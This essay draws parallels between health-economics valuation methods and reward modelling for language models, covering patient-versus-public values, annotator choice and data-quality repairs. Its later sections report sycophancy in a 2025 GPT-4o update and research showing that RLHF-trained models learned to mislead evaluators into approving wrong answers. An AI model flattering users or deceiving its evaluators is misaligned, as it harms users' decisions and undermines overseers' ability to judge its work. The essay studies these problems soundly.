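Developers often train separate reward models for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, then add their scores. Because the scores have no fixed unit, careless labeling in one dataset can change how the system balances the two qualities. Suppose one response leads another by 3 points on helpfulness and trails by 2.5 on harmlessness, so it should win by 0.5. If 20% of the helpfulness labels are random and the harmlessness labels are clean, the helpfulness lead shrinks to 1.83 and the response loses by 0.67.

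Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, object to simple addition for another reason. A very helpful response can make up for being dangerous, and training continues to reward extra helpfulness long after a response is helpful enough. They borrow an idea from economics, that each extra unit of a good is worth less to someone who already has plenty. In the version they settled on, a reward *r* with an acceptable level τ becomes

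ln(r − τ + 1) if r is above τ, and 2 × (r − τ) if it is not.

Differences below the acceptable level count double, and gains above it count for less the further they go. The researchers set τ to 0 and transformed only the harmlessness reward. The next table applies their formula to two invented responses.

| Score | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4 | 1.5 |
| Harmlessness | −1 | 1 |
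| Simple sum | 3 | 2.5 |
| Sum with harmlessness transformed | 2 | 2.19 |
| Same, after adding 1 to every harmlessness score | 4 | 2.60 |

The transformation makes the safer response B win, as intended. But in the last row, adding a point to every harmlessness score puts A back in front. This shift changes none of the reward model's predictions about which response annotators will choose, and it wouldn't affect the order if the scores were simply added. A threshold is meaningful only if the scale has a fixed zero, which pairwise training doesn't supply.

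Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose the threshold by trying several values and keeping the best. They tested the method on Gemma 2B, a small Google model. An AI judge found the resulting model's responses less harmful than those of a model trained on the simple sum in 75% of comparisons, and more helpful in 52%, excluding ties. The simple sum gave both rewards equal weight, so part of the improvement may come from putting more weight on avoiding harm. A developer who retrained the harmlessness model would need to choose the threshold again, because the new scores could be several points higher or lower.

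### What could anchor a response?

Some uses of a reward model need no anchor. Picking the best of several responses to one prompt requires only their order. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't need a zero either. Adding 10 points to every response to a prompt raises the reward for that prompt by 10 whatever the language model does, so it doesn't change which language model is best. But training does need a common unit across prompts if improving responses to one prompt makes responses to another worse.

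Scores need a zero when a decision depends on their level, such as whether to answer at all or whether a response is safe enough. The closest equivalent of "dead" may be no answer. Annotators could say whether the user would be better off with the response or with no answer, and a negative score would then mean the response is worse than no answer. A wrong dose would score below zero and a dull poem probably above it. As with "dead" in Korea, nearly everyone would agree about most responses, so these questions would show where a response falls on the scale only if it is close to zero. Those are the responses that matter when deciding whether to answer.

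If no answer is set at 0, a second fixed point, such as an expert's answer set at 1, would give every prompt a scale from 0 to 1. The scales still would not be comparable across prompts, because getting an expert's answer instead of none matters far more to someone with chest pain than to someone who wants a limerick. Health economists have a similar problem when they compare people, and they settle it by counting a year in full health the same for everyone, but counting every prompt the same would be a poor convention for a chatbot.

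To compare prompts, someone has to answer a question that covers more than one of them, such as which of two improvements matters more or how much money each is worth. The European surveys suggest a test for such answers. A developer could tell some annotators that an error affects 10 users and others that it affects 10,000, then ask each group how much it would be worth to fix the error for all of those users. If the amounts hardly differ, they can't be trusted as a common unit for comparing prompts.

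## Whose judgments should be collected?

Patients know what an illness is like, while most members of the public have to imagine it, so the two groups may value the same health state differently. Health economists have spent decades measuring how much their respondents' answers differ and arguing about whose answers a health service should use. Developers of language models face a similar choice, because the person who wrote a prompt, a hired annotator and a specialist may each prefer a different response.

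### How large is the gap between patients and the public?

Published estimates of the gap between patients' and the general population's valuations range from zero to large. Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues (2006), in *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*, combined 78 comparisons from 33 articles. The average difference was 0.01 or less and not statistically significant, whether patients valued their own health or a described health state.

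*Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) reports a later meta-analysis of 30 studies in which patients gave higher values than members of the public, health professionals and relatives. The difference was 0.20 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), so a randomly chosen patient would give a higher value than a randomly chosen non-patient only about 56% of the time.

The size of the gap varied with the method and with what the patients valued:

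| Method | Comparisons | Patients' average minus non-patients' |
|---|---|---|
| Time trade-off, all | 25 | 0.05 |
| Time trade-off, both groups valued a description | 22 | 0.02 |
| Time trade-off, patients valued their own health | 3 | 0.24 |
| Visual analogue scale | 22 | 0.04 |
| Standard gamble | 24 | 0.01 (not significant) |

Peeters suggests that the gamble shows no gap because its values bunch near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for a difference. Ten newer studies may partly explain the disagreement with Dolders and colleagues. Peeters adds that the earlier analysis included several results from the same sample, which may have led to errors.

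The 0.24 comes from only three studies, so its size is uncertain. But the pattern supports the distinction that Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2017) draw in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* between people valuing the health state they are in and valuing one they read about. That distinction may matter more than whether patients or the public answer, which the debate has mostly been about.

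A gap of 0.24 would change many funding decisions. Suppose the public values a chronic condition at 0.60 and patients who have it value their own health at 0.84. Curing a patient who has ten years to live gains 4 QALYs by the public's values but only 1.6 by the patients'. Keeping someone with the condition alive for ten more years gains 6 QALYs by the public's values and 8.4 by the patients'. Using patients' values instead of the public's therefore raises the estimated benefit of prolonging life and lowers that of a cure.

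Some older studies found gaps between these extremes. *Decision-making strategies* cites one in which dialysis patients rated their condition 0.56 and healthy people rated it 0.39, and another in which people with a colostomy rated it 0.92 and people without one rated it 0.80.

In other studies, patients gave the lower values. Rowen, Mulhern and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values*, asked 71 people with mild dementia and 78 members of the British public to value the same eight states by time trade-off. The patients' averages were 0.13 to 0.27 lower than the public's across all eight. Carers valued a similar set of states, and their averages were 0.06 to 0.32 below the public's.

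These differences may not be due to dementia alone. The patients were 78 years old on average and the public respondents 50. Adjusting for age and other characteristics made little difference, but only about 16 public respondents were over 65, so there were few people of similar age to compare. The public also did not know the survey was about dementia. The mildest description mentioned no worries, frustration or loneliness, yet patients valued it at 0.82, against 0.96 for the public. Perhaps the patients valued life with dementia as they knew it, including problems the description left out.

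QALY gains depend on the difference in value between two health states, so lower values do not always make treatment look less worthwhile. From the worst dementia state to the mildest, the patients' values rose by 0.84 and the public's by 0.77. A hypothetical drug that achieved this improvement would therefore produce a slightly larger QALY gain under the patients' values.

*Comparison of health state values derived from patients and individuals* (Gandhi, Tan and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern with EQ-5D states. Heart patients' values were 0.11 lower than the public's on average. After adjustment for age, education and similar characteristics, most of the difference was no longer significant, and heart patients valued mild states 0.08 higher than the public did. The difference between their values for better and worse states was still larger than the public's.

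Mental illness may be an exception to the usual pattern, in which patients value health states more highly than the public does. Brazier and colleagues cite evidence that people with experience of mental health problems give those states lower values than the public does. In large surveys in Sweden and China, anxiety and depression lowered people's ratings of their own health more than any other EQ-5D problem. Peeters's meta-analysis excluded studies of mental health, so its average may overstate how favourably patients in general see their conditions.

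### Why do patients and the public disagree?

Adaptation is the best-known explanation. People who lose the use of their legs learn to handle a wheelchair, take up new activities and change their minds about what matters. Healthy people tend to underestimate how much people adapt. According to Brazier and colleagues, someone who reads a description of blindness may base their valuation on going blind rather than on having been blind for years.

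Adaptation takes time and may not happen with every illness. Research summarised by the Office of Health Economics (OHE) found that people who had lived longer with diabetes, asthma or migraine rated their health higher than those with a recent diagnosis. It found no such pattern for depression or cancer.

If healthy people give low values because they overlook adaptation, reminding them of it should raise those values. *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation* (Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel, 2005) tested this with 359 people, who compared saving the lives of people with paraplegia with saving healthy people. Half first did an exercise about their own ability to adapt to bad events and to paraplegia. The exercise raised the value they placed on saving people with paraplegia, and nearly removed the difference in value between saving people who already had paraplegia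 and saving people who would newly develop it.

However, the exercise did not change people's utilities in a larger study, *Considering adaptation in preference elicitations* (Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel, 2008), which asked 1,117 Americans to value four chronic conditions. The researchers suspect that the exercise changes how people expect to feel but not how much they would give up to avoid the condition. The earlier study had asked about saving other people's lives, where a reminder that patients live well may have more influence.

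Hearing from patients seems to work better than thinking about oneself. In *The impact of disease adaptation information on general population values*, McTaggart Cowan, Tsuchiya and O'Cathain (2010) interviewed 200 people in South Yorkshire about three states of rheumatoid arthritis. Half valued the states, listened to recordings of patients describing how they coped, and valued the states again. Most of their values rose. The other half heard the recordings first and gave values similar to the first group's second set.

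The researchers took this similarity as evidence that people had not raised their values just to please the interviewer. But both groups had discussed the recordings with an interviewer before giving those answers, so both may have felt the same pressure. The recordings came from a website that supports patients, and two of the three were fairly optimistic. A different selection could have produced a smaller rise or a fall.

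Part of the gap may come from how people use the scale. After a serious illness, someone may come to use 70 out of 100 for a better state of health than they would have before. Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout (2013), in *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, followed 44 people with recent spinal cord injuries through rehabilitation. Before going home, they valued their current health and predicted how they would value it some months later. After some months at home, they valued their health again and recalled how it had been at the earlier interview.

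| Average value | Time trade-off | Visual analogue scale |
|---|---|---|
| Before going home | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Same period, as recalled later | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Prediction for life at home | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| At home | 0.69 | 0.65 |

On the visual analogue scale, the patients' marks fell slightly, from 0.67 to 0.65, after they went home. But they remembered their earlier health as 0.59, so by their own later standard they had improved. A change in the meaning of the marks would explain both results. Time trade-off values showed no such conflict, probably because a year meant the same thing both times. Individual time trade-off predictions were still often far off, but the errors largely cancelled in the average.

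Descriptions that lack detail are another cause. *Sick but satisfied* reports that people were more willing to live longer in poor health when the researchers added that the person was highly satisfied with life or health, and less willing when they added that satisfaction with health was low. Adding low satisfaction made no significant difference for a state with extreme pain, perhaps because respondents had already assumed it. Patients and the public can also read the same words differently. Brazier and colleagues mention a patient with a spinal cord injury who took "walking" on a questionnaire to include using a wheelchair to get around.

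### The case for each group

Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020), in *Whom should we ask?*, reviewed 82 articles and found 16 arguments for using patients' values and 19 for using the public's. The table lists some of the main ones, with objections.

| Argument | Supports | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Patients know what the condition is like | Patients | Some deny how ill they are or forget what full health is like |
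| The public overlooks adaptation | Patients | Adaptation can consist of expecting less from life |
| Social welfare is the sum of people's own valuations of their lives | Patients | Anyone may need treatment one day, so the public is affected too |
| Taxpayers fund the health service | Public | Paying for treatment does not make someone a good judge of an illness |
| Patients would gain by exaggerating how bad their condition is | Public | They often give higher values than the public, which makes a cure look less valuable |

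Those who favor asking patients and those who favor asking the general public each say the other group misjudges how much better one health state is than another. A healthy person may see little difference between two severe disabilities, while someone who has one of them knows how much being able to speak matters. Someone who has been ill for years may also be unable to tell how much better full health would be.

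Critics of using patients' values cite the happy slave, whose contentment does not show that slavery is harmless. Similarly, a patient who has stopped hoping to walk may report a good life and still have lost something that a health service should try to restore. But learning to use a wheelchair well is a real improvement, and there is no obvious reason to discount it. *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation* therefore separates the elements of adaptation before asking which of them make patients' ratings a doubtful guide to allocating resources.

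Helgesson and colleagues conclude that patients' values are probably more accurate, mainly because patients are better informed. They set aside the argument about taxpayers because it concerns who should decide how to spend money, not how bad an illness is. A country could let the public set priorities and still ask patients how bad their conditions are.

This distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle every case. Some economists see public health care as insurance, which people choose before they know which illness they will get. On that view, researchers should measure what healthy people would give up to avoid an illness, although those people should know what the illness is like. It is also hard to establish how accurate either group's judgments are. *Misimagining the Unimaginable* concludes that patients misreport their well-being and that healthy people mispredict how illness would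 make them feel.

### What Britain, Sweden and the Global Burden of Disease study chose

England's NICE uses the public's values. According to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, a page from the pharmaceutical industry's trade body, ABPI, NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new five-level value set, which also comes from the public. NICE had noted that the old values may no longer represent the British population, which has changed since researchers collected them in the 1990s.

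Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency (TLV) took the opposite position. In guidance quoted by Helgesson and colleagues, it preferred values from people who have the condition. TLV has since proposed repealing its 2003 advice on economic evaluations and invited comments until February 2026, so that guidance may change.

Sweden's approach is hard to use for severe health states. Researchers estimated values from 46,169 Swedes' assessments of their own health, but only about 0.1% of respondents (roughly 46 people) reported the worst level of mobility. People who are very ill may be unable to complete a time trade-off, and Brazier and colleagues doubt that it is ethical to ask someone with an incurable disease to imagine trading years of life for full health. If the people most affected by an illness don't take part, the average value from the rest will be too high.

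*Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* (von der Lippe, Devleesschauwer et al., 2020) reports that the 1996 Global Burden of Disease study first had a panel of ten health experts, rather than patients or the public, value 483 health states. Critics objected that the weights for the whole world came from so few people, all from one profession. Later rounds used answers from more than 60,000 members of the public in many countries to reflect the views of the global population. This made the weights more representative, but it did not show that the public judges illness more accurately than health experts do.

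### Who can judge a model response?

Suppose a manager asks a chatbot to write a letter dismissing an employee. At least four people could judge the result. The manager knows the facts and the intended tone, while a hired annotator sees only the request and the response. An employment lawyer can spot a sentence that breaks the law. The employee has to live with the consequences but will probably never be asked. These four could easily disagree about which of two drafts is better.

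Developers have relied heavily on hired annotators for training data. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had about 40 contractors compare responses, mostly to prompts its customers had written, so the contractors often had to guess what a customer wanted. They agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

An annotator who sees only a prompt lacks context, much like a healthy person reading a short description of an illness. "Is this a good diet?" has different answers for an athlete and for someone with kidney disease. In *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), Chaitanya Malaviya and colleagues gave judges extra information about what the user needed. The added context could reverse which of two models won, and it led judges to pay less attention to style. At least one cause of the patient–public gap, missing context, therefore clearly affects preference data too.

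The person who wrote the prompt has this context. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang et al., 2024) compared visitors' votes with the judgments of experts, who were graduate students asked to check facts before choosing. Visitors agreed with an expert on 72% to 83% of comparisons, and two experts agreed with each other on 79% to 90%. By this measure, ordinary users did almost as well as experts. But each comparison set GPT-4 Turbo against a clearly weaker model, so many choices were probably easy. The researchers attributed part of the remaining disagreement to users missing factual errors.

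### Differences between populations

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues designed the PRISM dataset, published in 2024, to find out how much it matters whose judgments are collected. It contains 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, held by 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The participants include samples meant to represent the populations of Britain and the United States.

Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from a language model. They then held up to six conversations, some on any subject they liked and others about values or controversial issues. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant scored each answer. Because the dataset links every score to a person, researchers can recalculate the models' ranking for any group. Kirk and colleagues found that people from different backgrounds raised different topics and that the ranking changed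 depending on whose scores were included.

This does not show that the groups would disagree about the same answer, because participants wrote their own prompts. If older people ask more about health and younger people more about relationships, a model that is good at medical questions will rank higher among older people even if everyone has the same taste. Health economists avoid this problem by giving both groups identical descriptions, but then they do not learn which situations people actually face. PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries, but they were English-speaking users of an online research platform, so they are not representative samples of those countries.

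In a larger project from 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues put the same questions to 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries. People's preferences varied far more than the responses of 21 leading models. The researchers also published Community Alignment, a dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons by annotators in five countries.

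Their results suggest that recruiting more widely will not reveal differences in values if the responses being compared are too similar. When two responses express the same outlook, a traditionalist and a liberal may both choose the one that is written more clearly, and the data will show agreement. Responses sampled from one model are often this similar, so Zhang and colleagues generated each set to contain responses that differed from one another. Health surveys rarely have this problem, because researchers write the health states and can make them as different as they like.

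Agreement can also depend on the question, since people can broadly agree with a company's rules and still differ widely over particular answers. In August 2025 OpenAI asked over 1,000 people around the world to rank responses to prompts where values matter, and compared the rankings with its published rules for model behaviour. It reported that people largely agreed with the rules, and it changed some of the rules where people disagreed.

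### Expert and lay judgments

Lay people are least reliable when an answer's quality depends on facts they can't check. Shruthi Shekar and colleagues, in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), showed 300 people answers to medical questions. Doctors wrote some of the answers and a language model wrote the rest. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into accurate and inaccurate. Participants found even the model's inaccurate answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors', and many said they would follow the advice.

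Training can make this weakness worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave paid evaluators a few minutes to decide whether each of a model's answers was correct. After the model was trained on human feedback, evaluators approved its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems, although it had not improved at either task.

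Experts are the obvious choice for such questions, but they are better judges only within their expertise. A doctor can tell whether a dose is safe, but a frightened patient can better judge whether the explanation makes sense and its tone helps. It is somewhat reassuring that in Peeters's meta-analysis, professionals and relatives gave visual analogue values close to those of patients, while the general public gave lower ones. Professionals and relatives may have come closer because they know people who live with the conditions.

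The objection that critics made to the ten experts of 1996 also applies to controversial prompts. A panel of lawyers can say what the law on assisted dying is, but it has no special authority on whether a chatbot should discuss the arguments for assisted dying. Helgesson and colleagues' distinction fits such cases well. A developer should ask the best-informed people whether a response is accurate. But when deciding what the model should be allowed to do, the developer needs a reason to give some people a say and not others, and knowledge is only one possible reason.

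### When users approve of a worse model

Users know what they asked for and whether they like the answer, but their approval can still mislead. For example, on 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

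In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Its automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong.

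Several things changed at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the sycophancy came from the thumb ratings. But two separate measures of users' approval failed to reveal it in advance. A thumb rating records how a user feels about one reply soon after reading it, and only some users give one. A user encouraged to quit a job may give a thumbs up that evening, long before they can know whether quitting was wise.

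Users may also approve of answers that harm someone else. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict in their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. The other people in these conflicts, who might have judged the answers differently, did not rate them.

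Health economists have worried that patients' vested interests might lead them to exaggerate to get treatment. Users who like flattery are not exaggerating, so asking them to be honest would not help. The happy slave is a closer parallel, because in both cases a sincere report of satisfaction may miss something that matters to the person's life.

Adaptation has no clear counterpart in ordinary preference data. The gap opens because a patient may live with an illness for decades and be changed by those years, whereas an annotator usually spends only a few minutes on a response. But people do get used to a particular chatbot. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained, and the company soon restored the older model for paying customers. The complaints may have reflected real advantages, habit or attachment. To tell these apart, researchers would have to follow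 the same users for months, as Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout followed their patients.

### What happens when a reward model pools different judges

Developers who collect judgments from several groups usually train a single reward model on all of them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), by Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, shows what such a model learns when it has no information about who made each judgment. If every pair of responses appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores rank the responses in the same order as Borda count, a voting method that scores each response by its average share of wins against the alternatives.

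Suppose someone asks about a sore knee, and the possible responses are a direct answer (A), the same answer with one warning (B), and a response that is mostly warnings (C). From best to worst, 60% of annotators rank them A, B, C. The other 40% are more cautious and rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
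| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each of the others with 60% of the votes, so a majority vote would choose it. B has the highest average win rate because it beats C every time. The Bradley–Terry model gives B a lead of about 0.31 points over A and predicts that annotators will choose B over A 58% of the time, but only 40% do. More data of the same kind would not correct this, because the model fits the scores to reproduce each response's total wins as closely as possible, and B has the most wins.

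B may still be a sensible choice, since nobody ranks it last, but its lead over A depends on C being in the data. Without C, the same annotators would put A ahead by 0.41 points. A developer can therefore change which response wins by changing what else the annotators see, even if nobody changes their mind. Krabbe's requirement that a health state's value should not depend on the other states shown fails here for a different reason. Each annotator is consistent, and the dependence comes from pooling their judgments.

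Pooling also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win with 60%. Paid annotators rarely know or care enough to try this, but campaigners trying to influence a public voting site might.

Groups from the same country with the same values can still judge responses differently if they are given different instructions. Anthropic's early public dataset combined comparisons in which annotators looked for the more helpful response with others in which they looked for the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on the mixture without indicating which instruction applied to each comparison. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, this model scored the harmful response higher much more often than a model trained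 only on the harmlessness comparisons.

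## Which repairs to health valuation could improve preference data?

Health economists have repaired one valuation method while using it. When the EuroQol Group gave its EQ-5D questionnaire five answer levels instead of three, it wrote a standard interview for valuing the new health states and built it into software. The first results had serious faults, so the group changed the interview several times over the following years, and researchers measured the effect of some of the changes.

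### Why NICE refused the first English value set

England, the Netherlands, China, Canada and Spain were the first to use the interview, in 2012 and 2013. Each respondent valued ten health states by time trade-off and then made seven choices between pairs of states. Stolk, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Overview, Update, and Lessons Learned From the International EQ-5D-5L Valuation Work*, report that answers clustered at a few values, mild states got surprisingly low values, and few respondents rated any state worse than dead. About 20% of respondents valued some other state below the worst one the questionnaire can describe.

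The software had recorded every click, so researchers could look for causes. Some interviewers had rushed. Others had never explained how to value a state worse than dead, and their respondents gave no negative values. Respondents could also save effort by calling two options equal early on, and it took fewer questions to reach 0.5 than a value just below 1. Some of the round numbers in Devlin and colleagues' English data may therefore come from the interview's sequence of questions.

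NICE would not use the English values until an independent team had examined the data and code. Hernandez Alava, Pudney and Wailoo (2020), in *The EQ-5D-5L value set for England*, checked whether respondents gave one state a lower value than another when it was worse in at least one area of health and better in none. 47% of respondents valued more than a fifth of their states inconsistently, about twice the rate for the older questionnaire. Between 52% and 94% gave at least one problematic answer, depending on which problems counted as serious.

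The range is wide because health economists have no agreed test for a bad answer. The researchers behind the value set, van Hout, Mulhern and colleagues (2020), replied to the review in an article with the same main title, arguing that many of its criticisms were misleading, mistaken or irrelevant. NICE also asked the economist Charles Manski for advice. In *NICE Expert advice on the EQ-5D-5L valuation set for England*, Manski (2019) agreed with the reviewers' main conclusions and thought the English interviews should count as a pilot. NICE rejected the value set and recommended a new study. Until that was ready, analysts had to convert five-level answers to the values from the 1990s.

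*UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L, a Generic Measure of Health-Related Quality of Life* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023) lists each criticism of the English study beside a remedy planned for the new one. The researchers aimed to use about 13 interviewers, compared with 48 in the English study, and added 16 health states to the usual 86. A separate team would check the data after the pilot, at three points during the main study, and at the end. According to a summary of *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), the interviews took place between January and September 2023, and 92% were by video. The worst state was valued at −0.567, close to the old value of −0.594.

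NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) calls the case for adopting the new values "strong". NICE had representatives on the study's steering group, so its approval is not fully independent evidence of quality, but other specialists had checked the data and reproduced the modelling.

### Practice tasks and monitored interviewers

In the current interview, the respondent first practises on life in a wheelchair. The interviewer uses this example to explain how to value states that are better and worse than dead, then gives three more practice states. During the study, the software flags an interview if any of these things happens:

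- The interviewer does not explain how to value states worse than dead.
- The wheelchair example takes less than three minutes.
- The respondent values the worst state at least 0.5 above some other state.
- The ten valuations take less than five minutes.

If 40% or more of an interviewer's interviews are flagged, the researchers drop that interviewer's data and retrain the interviewer. If this happens again, they remove the interviewer from the study.

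*Valuation of the EQ-5D-5L with composite time trade-off for the German population* used practice states and close monitoring, and about 6% of its data showed an inconsistency involving the worst state, compared with at least 20% in the first studies. Purba, Hunfeld and colleagues (2016) give a more detailed comparison from Indonesia in *Employing quality control and feedback to the EQ-5D-5L valuation protocol*. After 98 disappointing interviews, they stopped interviewing, retrained the interviewers for a day and then sent them regular feedback.

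| Problem | 98 interviews before retraining | 168 interviews after |
|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| Wheelchair example too short | 39.8% | 0.6% |
| No explanation of states worse than dead | 20.4% | 0.6% |
| Ten valuations finished too fast | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| Worst state clearly misplaced | 6.1% | 1.2% |
| Valuations of exactly zero | 28.1% | 3.9% |

Most of the flags concern what the interviewer did. An interviewer can avoid them by slowing down and covering every step, even if the respondent still does not understand. The last two rows are better evidence because they concern the respondents' answers, although misplaced worst states appeared in only six interviews before and two after. There was no control group, and the interviewers might have improved with practice anyway. But a study of 1,296 respondents in China, *Logical inconsistencies in time trade-off valuation of EQ-5D-5L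 health states*, also linked inconsistent answers to who conducted the interview and how.

OpenAI made a similar change between two projects on summarising text. In the first, from 2019, annotators approved of summaries that the researchers thought poor. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained annotators, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work. Annotators then agreed with a researcher on about 77% of comparisons, while two researchers agreed with each other on about 73%. The annotators had learned what the researchers wanted, but these figures don't measure whether readers would have wanted the same.

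This is a greater risk with annotators than with health interviews. Researchers can train an interviewer to explain a question and leave the respondent to answer it, but annotators are themselves the respondents. Explaining what "helpful" means in the instructions can prevent misunderstandings, but correcting annotators until they choose what the trainer would choose replaces their judgment. OpenAI selected contractors for InstructGPT partly by how well their rankings matched its researchers' own, which makes the data more uniform but also narrows whose preferences they contain.

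Even health interviewers sometimes cross this line. Some Indonesian respondents would not choose immediate death in a time trade-off because they believed every word they spoke was a prayer. One interviewer explained that the research was about opinions, not prayers, and reported that the respondent then gave "appropriate answers". The explanation may have cleared up a misunderstanding. But other respondents sincerely believed no illness justified giving up a year of life. Talking them out of it would have improved the statistics by removing a real view. Norway's interviewers had stricter instructions, according to *EQ-5D-5L value set for Norway*. They were to encourage people to think aloud but not comment on answers that seemed illogical.

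### Letting people review their own answers

The EuroQol Group also found a way to catch mistakes without telling respondents what to answer. After the ten valuations, the screen lists the health states from best to worst, as implied by the respondent's answers, and the respondent can mark any that seem out of place. Stolk and colleagues report that one in three respondents reconsidered at least one answer. Researchers in the same programme tested four other changes, including a warm-up ranking task and a different sequence of offers, and found that they made little difference.

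In *Evaluation of Split Version and Feedback Module*, the review reduced the share of respondents with inconsistent answers from 17.8% to 10.6% among 404 people in the Netherlands, and from 31.8% to 22.3% among 403 in Hong Kong. Some of this improvement is automatic, because respondents can withdraw an answer and are not asked for a new value. If someone values one state far too low and that answer conflicts with two others, withdrawing it removes both conflicts without revealing the right value. Even deleting answers at random would remove some conflicts.

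The review still has an advantage over most ways of cleaning data, because respondents decide which of their answers are wrong. Rowen and colleagues left the answers that respondents marked as wrong out of the UK value set, but had planned to keep inconsistent answers that respondents stood by. A developer who deletes labels that disagree with the majority can't tell which were careless and which reflect sincere disagreement.

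*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tried a related idea for reward models. Twenty-one people judged whether a computer-controlled agent behaved respectfully as it gathered apples from a grid where other agents had their own orchards. Each person first commented on a few varied examples. GPT-3.5 then suggested which features the person seemed to be judging by, proposed others, and asked whether they mattered. A language model used the whole conversation to predict that person's view of new examples. In a second study, nine people did the same for dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another.

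Each participant then judged 50 more cases, and the predictions were 9% to 12% more accurate than those of a version without the reflective dialogue. Reflection may have helped people work out what they thought, but the dialogue also gave the model more information about each person, which would improve its predictions even without reflection. The suggestions may also have influenced the labels, since participants judged the 50 cases after the dialogue. A person who hears "you seem to care about who owns the orchard" might start to judge by ownership. To separate these explanations, researchers could hold the dialogue with half of the participants and ask someone else to judge which group's labels were better reasoned.

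The review EuroQol uses would need some changes for chatbot responses. An annotator cannot rank 20 answers to 20 different prompts, but could revisit choices that conflict, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The screen would have to show both responses, since participants in Wu's experiment often defended a response they had rejected. It could also show a pattern, such as choosing the longer response in 18 of 20 pairs. That might reveal a habit the annotator would rather not have, but it might also lead someone who had good reasons for those choices to start picking shorter responses for balance.

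### Combining trade-offs and choices in one model

The time trade-off gives a number but is difficult, while pairwise choices are easier but give no fixed scale. A hybrid model uses both. It assumes that the same underlying values explain a person's trade-offs and choices, apart from a scaling factor *q*:

utility difference = q × difference in choice score.

If *q* is 0.2 and the choices put two health states 1.5 log-odds units apart, the choices count as evidence for a utility difference of 0.3. The time trade-off answers might suggest 0.4. The fitting procedure finds the value between 0.3 and 0.4 that makes both sets of answers together as likely as possible, giving more influence to the set with less random error. More data should also narrow the margins of error.

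Stolk and colleagues argue that combining time trade-off and choice data in a hybrid model is better if each method captures part of what people value and neither does so perfectly. Spain, England and Norway have all used hybrid models. Manski saw no foundation for the English one, because the choice questions never stated how long the health states would last. A respondent who imagines a day of severe pain may choose differently from one who imagines ten years, and either choice may be inconsistent with answers to a time trade-off that specifies ten years. Hernandez Alava and colleagues added that the two parts of the English model made incompatible assumptions about random error. The UK team then dropped the choice questions.

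Combining answers to two different questions improves precision more reliably than validity. If the questions measure different things, a hybrid model gives a precise estimate of a mixture of the two, which respondents were not asked about.

Developers have combined ratings and comparisons with modest success. Wang and colleagues' reward model improved slightly when they trained it on ratings first and then on comparisons. A developer could also fit both at once by minimising

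−log σ(r(w) − r(l)) + λ × (rating − a − b × r)²,

where *a* and *b* convert reward scores into points on the rating scale, and λ sets how much the ratings matter. The ratings could help to make scores for different prompts comparable, which comparisons alone cannot do. But this works only if annotators mean the same thing by 4 out of 5 for a poem and for a tax answer. Bansal and colleagues' annotators often favoured one response when rating and another when comparing, so a developer should first fit each kind of data separately and see where the results conflict. The conflicts may show that the two sets of instructions ask different questions.

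### Repeated questions and planted errors

Repeating a question shows how stable an answer is but does not improve it. The UK team's design suggests that repetition can also be a poor use of money when the aim is better predictions. Earlier research had shown that valuing more health states improved predictions, while collecting more answers about the same states did not. The same probably applies to reward models, which must generalise to prompts that nobody has judged.

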